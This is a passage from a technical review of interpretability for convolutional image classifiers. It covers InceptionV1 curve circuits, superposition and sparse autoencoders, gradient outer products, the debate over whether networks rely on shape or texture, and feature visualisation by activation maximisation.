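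For unit 345 in the same layer, the expansion hides the interaction. This unit detects boundaries between fine and smooth patterns, whichever side the fine pattern is on, by combining both kinds of high–low frequency detector. A conv2d2 unit that detects fine patterns excites one kind and inhibits the other at a given place, so its expanded weights to unit 345 nearly cancel out. This is the same cancellation as with *V* and −*V*, but in a trained photograph classifier. Voss and colleagues suggest computing the largest gradient that any input could produce between the two units, or examining the gradients for real images, though the second method requires data.

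The steps described so far differ in what they require:

| Step | Needs images | Needs an iterative search |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of weights between two channels | No | No |
| Expanded weights | No | No |
| Matrix factorisation | No | Yes, for the factors |
| Labels from feature visualisation | No | Yes, for a picture |
| Labels from top-ranked images | Yes | No |

A weight diagram with feature visualisations at both ends can therefore be data-independent, but it isn't a weight-only picture.

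### How InceptionV1 detects curves

The best-studied circuit leads to ten units in mixed3b that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each in a different orientation. The main inputs to these units are line units and less selective curve units in mixed3a. Olah and colleagues show the 5 by 5 weights from one mixed3a curve unit to one mixed3b curve unit. If both have the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. At each point along the large curve, the mixed3a unit detects a piece of curve that runs in roughly the same direction.

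If the early unit has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. If the orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side where they match better. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the curve from one full curve unit to the next. Olah and colleagues call this symmetry equivariance.

Even these grids are approximate, because each one combines a 1 by 1 bottleneck convolution with the 5 by 5 convolution that follows it and ignores the ReLU between them.

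The weights imply that a curve of the opposite orientation should lower a unit's value. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, found this for unit 379 on ImageNet photographs. The images with the most negative values before the ReLU contained curves more than 45 degrees away from the unit's own orientation. The unit's value before the ReLU averages about −200 and is positive in 11% of cases.

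Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images without a curve, drawing equal numbers from each range of activation. The strongest activations came reliably from curves. But strong activations are so rare that, across the whole dataset, most of the images labelled as curves would produce a weak response or none. When images are weighted by the activation they cause, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and closer inspection revealed faint curves in many images labelled as having none. The weights clearly match the strongest responses, but it is much less certain that they match the weak responses that make up most of the unit's activity.

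They multiplied the activations in mixed3a by the weights to see which part of a photograph had activated the unit. They treated the unit's value before its ReLU as a linear function of mixed3a, which is also an approximation because the bottleneck has a ReLU. The method needs an image for the activations and a search to turn the result into a picture.

Drawn curves gave cleaner results. The best ones raised the unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. An angle made of two straight lines also activated the unit, but less strongly, when one line followed the curve's tangent. This is consistent with the unit adding up evidence from short pieces. However, very small changes in a drawing's orientation or curvature sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations, a sensitivity that isn't apparent from the smooth arc of weights.

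Curve units appear in four successive layers. Those in conv2d2 are small and, like those in mixed3a, also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees. The ten in mixed3b do not, probably because they have negative weights on early units of the opposite orientation. In mixed4a, the distinction between shape and object detectors becomes less clear. Unit 406 seemed to detect upward curves and also curves at two other angles, which was harder to explain. Photographs then showed that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant.

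Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested their account by building the circuit themselves, setting every weight by hand. As in the natural circuit, Gabor filters feed simple line units, these feed better line units and early curves, and lines and early curves feed the final curve units. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, but units for different orientations are rotated copies, which greatly reduces the number that have to be worked out separately. The artificial units responded to drawn curves approximately as the natural ones do across a range of radii and orientations.

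Most interpretations of a filter are never tested this rigorously, since a wrong account of the weights would be unlikely to produce working curve detectors. However, the artificial units were less robust to colour and texture than the originals, so some of what the plan leaves out must matter for photographs. The many small weights that Olah and colleagues could not explain are an obvious candidate.

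It also remains unexplained why the natural units respond slightly more to a curve when short lines cross it at right angles, like the marks around a clock face. Such curves may be common in photographs. Cammarata and colleagues also suggest the effect may be a by-product of a shortcut in how the network builds its curve detectors. If so, a picture of the unit would include marks with no purpose of their own.

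Olah and colleagues found similar curve detectors and high–low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a version of ResNet-50. They call this evidence anecdotal because they had not checked that the same weights connect the same features in each network.

### Units that mix several features

Larger features in InceptionV1 combine parts in a similar way, but often include alternatives. For example, over several layers, the network has separate units for dog heads facing left and facing right. The two groups inhibit each other, and a later unit responds to either. That unit's template would overlay heads facing both ways, even though earlier units detect them separately.

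Other units combine things that have nothing in common. Unit 55 in mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic. If a unit's incoming weights are a sum of the weights needed for several features, with strengths $\alpha_j$, its template is the same sum of their templates:

$$t=\sum_j\alpha_j\,t_j$$

A picture of *t* superimposes the features without showing where one ends and the next begins. Labelled weights are no easier to read, because if two connected units each have five meanings, one grid of weights stands for 25 possible connections between those meanings.

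Some of this mixing seems to be useful to the network. In mixed4c, one unit detects cars by combining windows above with wheels below. The next layer instead spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units. A layer with *n* units can represent only *n* features at exact right angles to one another, but many more at nearly right angles. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can still tell them apart.

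Combining the right units can bring a mixed feature back out. Suppose that unit *c* has the template $g_c+a_c r$, where $g_c$ is its own pattern (a dog, say) and *r* is the shared one (the car). A filter that weights each unit by $a_c$ then has the template

$$\sum_c a_c\,(g_c+a_c r)=\sum_c a_c g_c+\Big(\sum_c a_c^2\Big)r$$

Every unit adds to the car with the same sign, while the dog patterns differ and can partly cancel. The difficulty is finding the weights $a_c$.

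Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used a sparse autoencoder to find such combinations. This is a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations *x* as

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where each direction $d_i$ is a list of strengths over the layer's units, and $f_i(x)$ is the activation of that feature. A penalty on the feature activations keeps most of them at zero for any given input. There can be more features than units, eight times as many in Gorton's autoencoders for mixed3a and mixed3b. Gorton trained them on activations from ten positions in each ImageNet training image.

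The ten curve units leave gaps at some orientations, where none of them responds strongly. Cammarata and colleagues had noticed these gaps and pointed out that other units in the layer, which respond to curves in two different orientations, help to fill them. Gorton tested the autoencoder's features on the same kind of drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known curve units, and others responded to curves in the missing orientations. A survey of single units, with or without weight-only templates, would have missed the second group.

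Unit 359, one of the double-curve units, split mainly into three features, which were a curve in each orientation and a remaining double curve. Gorton suspected that the remaining double curve was a flaw in the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. The double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew. The growth is more convincing than the weakening, because a stronger penalty tends to shrink activations in general.

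The evidence consists of selected examples, and Gorton considers them representative but does not systematically defend that claim. For mixed3b, the main experiments used only the units in the 5 by 5 branch, one of several parallel sets of filters in the layer. In a later autoencoder for all of mixed3b, many features were spread across branches. Curve features were among the most concentrated in the 5 by 5 branch, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight there.

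Gorton identified the features from dataset images and feature visualisation, not from weights. One could decode a feature to pixels by summing its units' templates, each multiplied by the autoencoder's encoder weight for that unit. The picture would depend on training images through those weights, just as Lee and colleagues' digit pictures depended on the matrix that reversed their compression.

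### Filter covariance and the gradient over patches

Reading a circuit shows what the trained weights do, but not why training produces them. In *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) propose that a layer's filters come to emphasise the patterns that most affect the network's output. They state this as a relation between two matrices.

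To form the first, write each filter of a layer as one row $w_k$ of a matrix *W*, with an entry for each value in the patch of input it covers. The convolutional neural feature matrix is

$$F=W^\top W=\sum_k w_k w_k^\top$$

which is proportional to the covariance of the filters, without subtracting their mean. A single filter −1, 0, 1 gives

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&0&0\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

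The diagonal shows that the two outer pixels matter, and the −1 in the corners shows that the filter takes the difference between them. The opposite filter, 1, 0, −1, gives the same matrix. Opposite filters therefore add up in *F*, whereas they can cancel in a composite kernel. But the individual filters can't be recovered from *F*, because many sets of filters share the same matrix.

The second matrix is the average gradient outer product over patches. For *n* training images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it is

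$$G=\frac1n\sum_{p=1}^{n}\sum_{i,j}\nabla_{ij}f(x_p)\,\nabla_{ij}f(x_p)^\top$$

where *f* is the network's output and $\nabla_{ij}$ is its gradient with respect to the patch at position (*i*, *j*) of the layer's input. Large entries mark the parts of a patch where small changes alter the output most. Computing *F* requires only the weights, while *G* also requires images, though no search.

Beaglehole and colleagues conjecture that *F* is proportional to *G* in every convolutional layer after at least one pass through the training data. They tested this on all the ImageNet-trained AlexNet, VGG and ResNet models in the deep-learning library PyTorch. The Pearson correlation between the entries of the two matrices was above 0.9 in most cases, including every layer of AlexNet and VGG13. For ResNets, they checked only the first convolution in each block. Correlations were also high for a smaller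 network trained on five other datasets. Larger patches lowered them slightly, and max pooling raised them.

Some resemblance is unavoidable. By the chain rule, the gradient for a patch is $W^\top$ times the gradient for the filter outputs at that position, so

$$G=W^\top S\,W$$

where *S* is the corresponding average for the outputs. Whatever the weights, *G* can contain only patterns that the filters already contain, and if *S* is a multiple of the identity matrix, *F* and *G* are exactly proportional. The comparison with untrained networks is therefore essential. Beaglehole and colleagues found lower correlations before training, which indicates that training brings the two matrices closer together.

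They also prove the relation for a single step of gradient descent, but the proof assumes that all the filters start at zero and that the rest of the network initially responds the same way to every patch position. After one step, every filter is a multiple of the same pattern *u*, a sum of the training patches weighted by their labels. The gradient for any patch is also a multiple of *u*, so both matrices are proportional to $uu^\top$. A trained layer has many different filters and starts from random weights, so the evidence for real networks is the measured correlations.

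A model without trained filters provides further evidence. A convolutional kernel machine classifies a new image by comparing its patches with those of the training images, using a fixed similarity formula. Beaglehole and colleagues fitted one to photographs of house numbers, computed *G*, used it to reweight the patches in the formula, and repeated the process. The final matrix most strongly amplified patterns that resembled edge detectors, and applying it to ImageNet photographs brought out their edges. A deeper version repeats the procedure layer by layer, with random filters drawn to match each layer's *G*. The table gives the accuracy on test images.

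| Dataset | Fixed kernel | With *G*, one layer | With *G*, up to several layers | Three-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 81.4% | 85.0% | 87.3% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.6% | 37.6% | 37.6% | 29.8% |
| Traffic signs | 91.8% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| Handwritten characters | 86.0% | 86.7% | 87.6% | 88.4% |

The learned patterns helped most with house numbers and hardly at all with the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Using more than one layer of them helped only with house numbers and handwritten characters, so these results provide little evidence that the same process builds the deep features of a photograph classifier.

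Beaglehole and colleagues conclude that the average gradient outer product is the mathematical origin of edge detectors in convolutional networks. The kernel experiment shows that it can produce them without backpropagation, but a high correlation in a finished network does not establish that the gradient outer product drove the training. They also suggest that edge detectors come from the task and not from any particular architecture, but the kernel machine also compares images patch by patch, which is the main architectural choice of a convolutional network.

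In the first layer, the entries of *F* refer to pixels, so a reader can interpret the matrix directly. In mixed3b, they would refer to the hidden channels of mixed3a, so finding a curve among them would require the same channel labels as reading the weights one grid at a time.

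## Do classifiers assemble shapes, or collect textures?

Templates that progress from edges to small patterns to whole classes are consistent with two accounts of how a network recognises an object. Later layers might combine parts in a particular spatial arrangement, recognising a car as a row of windows above a pair of wheels. Or they might detect only which local patterns occur in the image, largely regardless of where. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) calls these accounts the shape hypothesis and the texture hypothesis. It defines a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture crowded with bottles is a texture, although a single bottle is an object.

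In its purest form, the texture hypothesis turns the score for class *c* into an average over patches:

$$s_c(x)=\frac1N\sum_{p=1}^{N} w_c\cdot\varphi(x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ is the patch of the image at position *p*, φ lists the features found in it, and $w_c$ weights them as evidence for the class. Rearranging the patches doesn't change the sum. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) points out that five loose wheels would then provide more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of one.

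### Textures from feature correlations

In 2015, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a network trained to recognise objects also captures textures remarkably well. They passed a picture of a texture through VGG-19 and summarised each layer by its Gram matrix,

$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

where $F_{ik}$ is the activation of channel *i* at position *k*. An entry is large if two channels tend to be active in the same places. For example, if two channels have activations of (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1) at three positions, their entry is 0 + 0 + 2 = 2. Reordering the positions in the same way for both channels leaves it at 2. But if only the second channel changes, to (3, 0, 1), the entry rises to 5, because its strongest response now coincides with a response in the first. The matrix discards where features occur and keeps which ones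 occur together.

To make a new texture, Gatys and colleagues started from white noise and changed it by gradient descent until its Gram matrices matched those of the original. Like inversion, the method therefore needs both an image and optimisation. Matching only the lowest layer gave little more than noise. Matching all layers up to the fourth pooling layer gave textures almost indistinguishable from the originals, although the method sometimes failed on regular structures such as brick walls. It also failed with random weights, so it depends on the trained filters.

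When the original was a photograph of an object scene, the synthesised image kept small regions intact but scrambled their arrangement. These regions grew with the units' receptive fields as more layers were included. Some information about position also survived. A yellow box near the bottom left corner of one original reappeared near the same corner of the synthesised image. Gatys and colleagues traced this to channels that are active only along the image border, probably because of zero padding.

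They then trained a linear classifier to recognise ImageNet classes from the Gram matrix of the last pooling layer. The correct class was among its five best guesses (top-5 accuracy) for 87.7% of images, compared with 88.6% for the full network. Evidently, classification hardly needs the layer's spatial layout. But a unit in that layer has a receptive field 268 pixels wide, which is wider than the 224-pixel images. It could therefore detect a whole object with every part in place, and the Gram matrix would still record its response. The result is compatible with both hypotheses.

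### Does every filter extract a texture?

Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2016) made a much broader claim about the filters of VGG-19, stated in their paper's title, *Every Filter Extracts a Specific Texture in Convolutional Neural Networks*. To visualise a filter, they took a photograph's activations in that filter's layer, summed all the channels at each position, and assigned the total to the filter's channel. They set every other channel to zero and searched for an image that would produce these altered activations. The resulting images were repeating patterns, with more colours and more intricate structure in higher layers.

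Xia and colleagues show results from two photographs for the first five channels in each of five layers, which is 25 of the network's 5,504 filters, or less than half a percent. They did not pick the filters for their appearance. Each filter gave a similar pattern for both photographs, so the pattern probably comes from the filter, but they report no measurements of this similarity and no comparison with random weights.

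The main weakness is that the method itself produces repetition, which a larger sample would not fix. It requires a response from one filter wherever the photograph activated anything in the layer, which is nearly everywhere. A unit that detects whole eyes, with lid, iris and pupil in their proper places, would therefore yield a field of eyes. By Geirhos and colleagues' definition, that is a texture, just like the crowd of bottles. The experiment supports the claim that these 25 filters each have a characteristic pattern, but it cannot distinguish texture detectors from shape detectors.

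### A classifier that ignores arrangement

Brendel and Bethge built networks, called BagNets, whose outputs follow the averaging formula by design. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with many of its 3 by 3 convolutions replaced by 1 by 1 convolutions, so that the top units have receptive fields of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels. A linear classifier scores each patch separately for every class, and the network averages these scores over the image, so it cannot relate a wheel on the left to a wheel on the right.

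Patches of 17 pixels were enough for a top-5 accuracy of 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet, and patches of 33 pixels reached 87.6%. Earlier classifiers of this kind, which used hand-designed features, had reached about 75%. The most influential patches showed that the network recognised the tench, a large fish, mainly by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers in the training photographs hold up their catch.

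A BagNet's accuracy shows that ImageNet can largely be solved without long-range arrangement. Brendel and Bethge offer two tests of whether ordinary networks solve it that way. In one, they used texture synthesis to scramble photographs. VGG-16's top-5 accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, though people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. The comparison somewhat favours the network, because the synthesis preserves the statistics of a VGG network's features and not those of human vision.

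For the other test, they covered patches of an image with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together. If the parts of an image contribute independently, the separate changes $\delta_i$ add up to the joint change:

$$s(x)-s\Big(x+\sum_i\delta_i\Big)=\sum_i\big[s(x)-s(x+\delta_i)\big]$$

The two sides match exactly in a BagNet if the covered patches are far enough apart. In VGG-16 they were closely correlated for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, and the correlation was weaker in deeper, more accurate networks.

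A classifier can show this kind of independence and still depend on how the parts of an image are arranged. Any linear function of the pixels satisfies the equation, including the inner product with one of LeNet's whole-digit templates, but cutting up a 3 and shuffling the pieces would destroy its match with the template. The covering test therefore supports the texture hypothesis for VGG-16 only in combination with the scrambling test. Brendel and Bethge could not run the scrambling test on ResNets or DenseNets because the synthesis method does not work on them.

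### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people and networks classify images by shape or by texture when the two conflict. They used style transfer, a successor to Gatys and colleagues' texture synthesis, to give the object in one image the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used only source images that four ImageNet networks classified correctly. Ten people and the same four networks then each sorted the 1,280 hybrids into 16 everyday categories. The table counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

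| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

To find out whether the preference comes from the network's design or from its training, they repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The paintings' textures carry no information about the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape in 81% of its decisions, so the same design can learn either preference. BagNets trained on the repainted pictures did badly, which suggests the repainting removes most of the useful local evidence.

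| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet (top-5) | Trained and tested on repainted ImageNet (top-5) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias comes from ImageNet itself. Training puts little pressure on a network to learn global shape if local patterns are already enough to classify the images.

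### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, September 2025) argues that the hybrids cannot support this conclusion. The transferred textures bring colours and pieces of contour with them. They cover the background as well as the object, which gives them an advantage in any network that adds up evidence over the whole image. The people in the experiment also answered by clicking on icons, which are simple shapes. A further objection is that a network's choice between conflicting cues may reflect how conspicuous each one is, and the network might still depend on the rejected cue when it classifies ordinary photographs.

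Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 images for each of 16 categories, mostly those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grey. Twenty people saw the images for a fifth of a second each and chose from written category names instead of icons.

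The study covered eight convolutional networks and four vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to each other through a mechanism called attention. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained for some of these models.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
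| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT (transformer trained on images with captions) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

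Shuffling small pieces did by far the most damage in every network. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture, and that modern training can considerably reduce the reliance on local shape. The result also held across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with reduced texture and 24% with disrupted local shape. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. The exceptions included corn, zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls, which all have conspicuous repeating patterns.

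The features a network relied on also depended on the kind of images it was trained on. When texture was reduced, ResNet-50s trained on satellite and aerial images lost much more accuracy than classifiers trained on photographs. Most ResNet-50s trained on medical images depended heavily on colour.

Shuffling adds artificial edges where the pieces meet, so Burgert and colleagues also drew the seams of a shuffled image over the unshuffled original. For the ResNet-50 with basic training and an 8 by 8 grid, the seams alone reduced the remaining accuracy to 54.0%, and shuffling reduced it to 6.9%. As the researchers say, the seams cannot account for the whole effect, but in this case they might account for about half. The seams mattered less for ConvNeXt V2, which kept 91.1% with seams and 34.7% after shuffling.

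Each piece of a 6 by 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel patch, the largest a BagNet can use, fits inside one piece at only about 2% of positions. A pure bag-of-features classifier would therefore also lose most of the patches it recognises, even though it ignores their arrangement by design. A sharp fall under this test shows that a network depends on patterns a few dozen pixels wide, but not whether it relates those patterns to one another.

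Geirhos and colleagues' texture hypothesis was that textures matter more than *global* object shapes. The 3 by 3 grid, with pieces about 75 pixels wide, is a better test of this, and its results are close to theirs. In 11 of Burgert and colleagues' 12 networks, reducing texture lowered accuracy more than shuffling the large pieces did, while in people it lowered accuracy less. The margins are small, and neither alteration completely removes the cue it targets. Still, much of the disagreement is about whether to call a pattern 30 pixels wide a texture or a local shape. The two groups also agree that a convolutional design does not determine the preference, since both changed it by changing the training.

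### Responses in 2026

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, support part of the criticism of the hybrids. When they asked people to identify the texture in hybrid images, agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for shapes. They also object to reporting only a ratio, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same ratio as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The standard scoring also includes only a few categories, so it can count a network's second or third choice as its answer.

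Their replacement uses separate images for shape and texture, with ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten mainly by texture, such as brain coral. The score for each cue is the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank of the correct label among all the network's predictions. For a ResNet-50, texture made up 0.49 of the combined score, compared with 0.77 on the hybrids. This agrees with Burgert and colleagues, but Kim and colleagues selected and cleaned their images so that networks would recognise both cues well, which pushes the score towards one half. The new test measures what a network can recognise when a cue appears alone. It doesn't show which cue the network follows in an ordinary photograph, where both are present.

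Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, used a similar method to Burgert and colleagues but reached the opposite conclusion. They object that shuffling may destroy more useful information than smoothing does. The measures Burgert and colleagues used to check their alterations cannot settle this, because moving an image sideways by five pixels sharply lowers its shape scores without making the object harder to recognise.

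Jiang and colleagues therefore estimated how much each alteration blurs the distinctions between categories. They described every image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculated the ratio *J* of the scatter between categories to the scatter within them. The damage is

$$\text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

which is 0 if the categories remain as distinct as before. They reduced texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape by warping the image with a flexible grid, which leaves no seams. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under warping, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as stronger reliance on texture.

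Jiang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the matching, but they also changed both alterations. At one fixed setting of each, with no matching, four of the five networks already did worse under blur than under warping. ResNet-50 kept 64.1% of its accuracy under blur and 72.3% under warping. The choice of alterations may therefore explain much of the difference. Blur, which was meant to reduce texture, also lowered one of the two shape measures by more than 40% at that setting. The damage scale depends on a feature space with up to 512 dimensions, fitted to the same 800 images that it measures, so some of the separation between the clean categories may be accidental. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks, images and features they used.

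### What a template leaves open

A template shows which local pattern a unit matches, and that pattern can be the same whether the classifier assembles shapes or collects textures. A BagNet and an ordinary ResNet-50 could both contain a unit whose template is a small piece of tyre. The two networks would differ in whether later layers use where the tyre is relative to everything else.

Decoding the class scores themselves does not settle the matter, because many photograph classifiers, including ResNet-50 and InceptionV1, use global average pooling before the last layer. Suppose that a unit with template *t* slides across the image one pixel at a time, and the network averages its *N* responses. With the nonlinear steps left out, the weight of pixel *m* in the combined template is

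$$T(m)=\frac1N\sum_p t(m-p)=\frac1N\sum_n t(n)$$

for every pixel far enough from the border, since each entry of *t* falls on that pixel exactly once. The result is a flat field of one shade or colour. For the edge filter with rows −1, 0, 1, whose entries add up to zero, the field is blank. If the unit moves in larger steps, the field repeats at intervals of one step. A repeating class template would thus come from the averaging, and it would be no evidence that the network recognises the class by its texture.

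LeNet has no such averaging, so its digit templates keep each stroke in place, and how well they match an image depends on how the strokes are arranged. But the digits have no texture, so LeNet had little besides shape to learn from.

Weights show how features are arranged inside a receptive field. For instance, InceptionV1's curve detectors combine short lines at successive points along an arc. But most of InceptionV1's decisions on the hybrids followed the texture. A network can therefore contain units that assemble shapes even though its class scores depend mostly on other evidence. Measuring how much the scores depend on arrangement requires images in which the arrangement has changed.

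## How do gradient-based methods draw the same filters, and what does regularisation add?

Activation maximisation includes the ReLU and pooling steps that a weight-only template leaves out, because it follows the gradient of the actual network. For a first-layer unit, it returns the filter itself. In deeper layers, it tends to return noise unless a regulariser makes the image look more natural. Each regulariser adds an assumption about images that does not come from the network. Some recent methods derive that assumption from photographs, so they depend on data.

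### The search, step by step

The search looks for an image *x* that maximises

$$J(x)=s(x)-\lambda R(x)$$

where *s*(*x*) is the unit's response, *R*(*x*) is the regulariser's penalty and λ sets its strength. It has four steps:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient of *J* with respect to every pixel, keeping the weights fixed.
3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image: $x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\nabla J(x)$.
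4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, compare optimising the image with training, which also follows a gradient but changes the weights instead. They used 1,000 steps per picture. The search stops near a local maximum, so different starting noise can lead to different pictures.

The response *s* can be that of a single unit, a whole channel or a class. For classes, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got better pictures by maximising the score before the softmax than the probability after it. A search can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of other classes, without adding evidence for the class itself. If there are two classes and both score 5, each has a probability of 50%, and lowering one score to 0 raises the other class's probability to over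 99%.

Most pictures in *Feature Visualization* are made by maximising a channel's total response over all positions. If the response is measured before the ReLU, this objective cannot recover even a first-layer filter, because summing over positions flattens the picture, as global average pooling does. If it is measured after the ReLU, the optimisation strengthens the pattern wherever the starting noise already resembles it, and copies fill the image. Repetition in such a picture is therefore not evidence that the channel detects a texture.

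### Where the search agrees with the weights

For a linear unit with weights *w* and bias *b*, and a penalty on the squared length of the image (an L2 penalty), the objective is

$$J(x)=w\cdot x+b-\lambda\lVert x\rVert^2,\qquad \nabla J(x)=w-2\lambda x$$

The gradient is zero at $x^*=w/(2\lambda)$, which is the filter at a different contrast. Each step multiplies the current image's distance from $x^*$ by 1 − 2ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.5 the factor is 0.9, so after 50 steps about half a percent of the starting distance remains.

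When a ReLU follows the filter and the starting noise gives a negative value before the ReLU, the gradient of the response is zero, and the penalty fades the image to blank. With no bias, this happens for about half of all random starts. Maximising the value before the ReLU avoids the problem.

In a deeper layer, the gradient at an image is the unit's exact template for that image. A search with an L2 penalty therefore settles where

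$$\nabla s(x^*)=2\lambda x^*$$

so its result is a multiple of its own exact template.

The search and the weight-only template can still match beyond the first layer. In the corner detector's composite kernel *T*, the copies of the edge filters *V* and *H* overlap so that a growing vertical edge can open the gate for the horizontal one, and vice versa. If the starting noise opens either gate, the search ends at a multiple of *T*.

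For other units, each method misses something that the other finds. The unit that adds the rectified responses of *V* and −*V* has a blank weight-only template, whereas the search returns *V* or −*V*, depending on the noise. Now take a unit that subtracts one rectified response from another:

$$z(x)=\max(V\cdot x,\,0)-\max(H\cdot x,\,0)$$

Its weight-only template is *V* − *H*, which correctly shows that a horizontal edge lowers the response, but the search returns only *V*. Once *H* · *x* is negative, the second ReLU outputs zero and lowering *H* · *x* further does not raise the response, so the penalty removes the remaining *H* component from the input. A second search, for the input that lowers the response most, would recover *H*. So a single picture from activation maximisation can omit features that lower a unit's response, such as the opposing curves for InceptionV1's curve detectors.

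### Why deep searches end in noise

Without a regulariser, the search in a deep layer mostly produces fine, high-contrast patterns that look like static. *Feature Visualization* says that nobody fully understands why, but traces part of the problem to strided convolutions and pooling, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

A one-dimensional filter with three equal weights, (1, 1, 1), that moves two pixels at a time shows how the checkerboard arises. Each position covers three pixels, so neighbouring positions share one. If every position receives a gradient of 1 from the layer above, the pixels receive gradients that alternate between 2 and 1, even though the filter is smooth. Max pooling makes the gradient more uneven, because only one value in each block receives any of it. The same uneven overlap affects weight-only templates of strided networks.

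The network's own sensitivity also contributes to the noise. Zhu and Cangelosi point out that classifiers react strongly to small, fine-grained changes, which is also why adversarial examples, images altered very slightly, can change the predicted class. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that networks trained to resist such alterations show fewer of these noisy patterns. The noise therefore partly reflects what the unit responds to, and a regulariser that removes it hides that information.

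Photographs rarely contain such patterns. Their contrast falls as detail gets finer, roughly in inverse proportion to spatial frequency. If a filter gives equal weight to broad stripes and to stripes ten times as fine, the broad stripes in photographs would typically contribute about ten times as much to its response. Yet both the filter's own picture and the L2 search show the two at equal strength.

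### What each remedy imposes

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that a penalty acts as a hidden assumption about which images are likely. Maximising *s* − λ*R* gives the most probable image under a distribution proportional to $e^{s(x)-\lambda R(x)}$. When *s* is constant, the distribution is proportional to $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$ alone, which is the assumption the regulariser adds.

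Simonyan and colleagues used the L2 penalty for class pictures in 2013. Using it amounts to assuming that every pixel varies independently, as in white noise. The penalty keeps the contrast finite but treats coarse and fine patterns alike, so it doesn't specifically suppress static.

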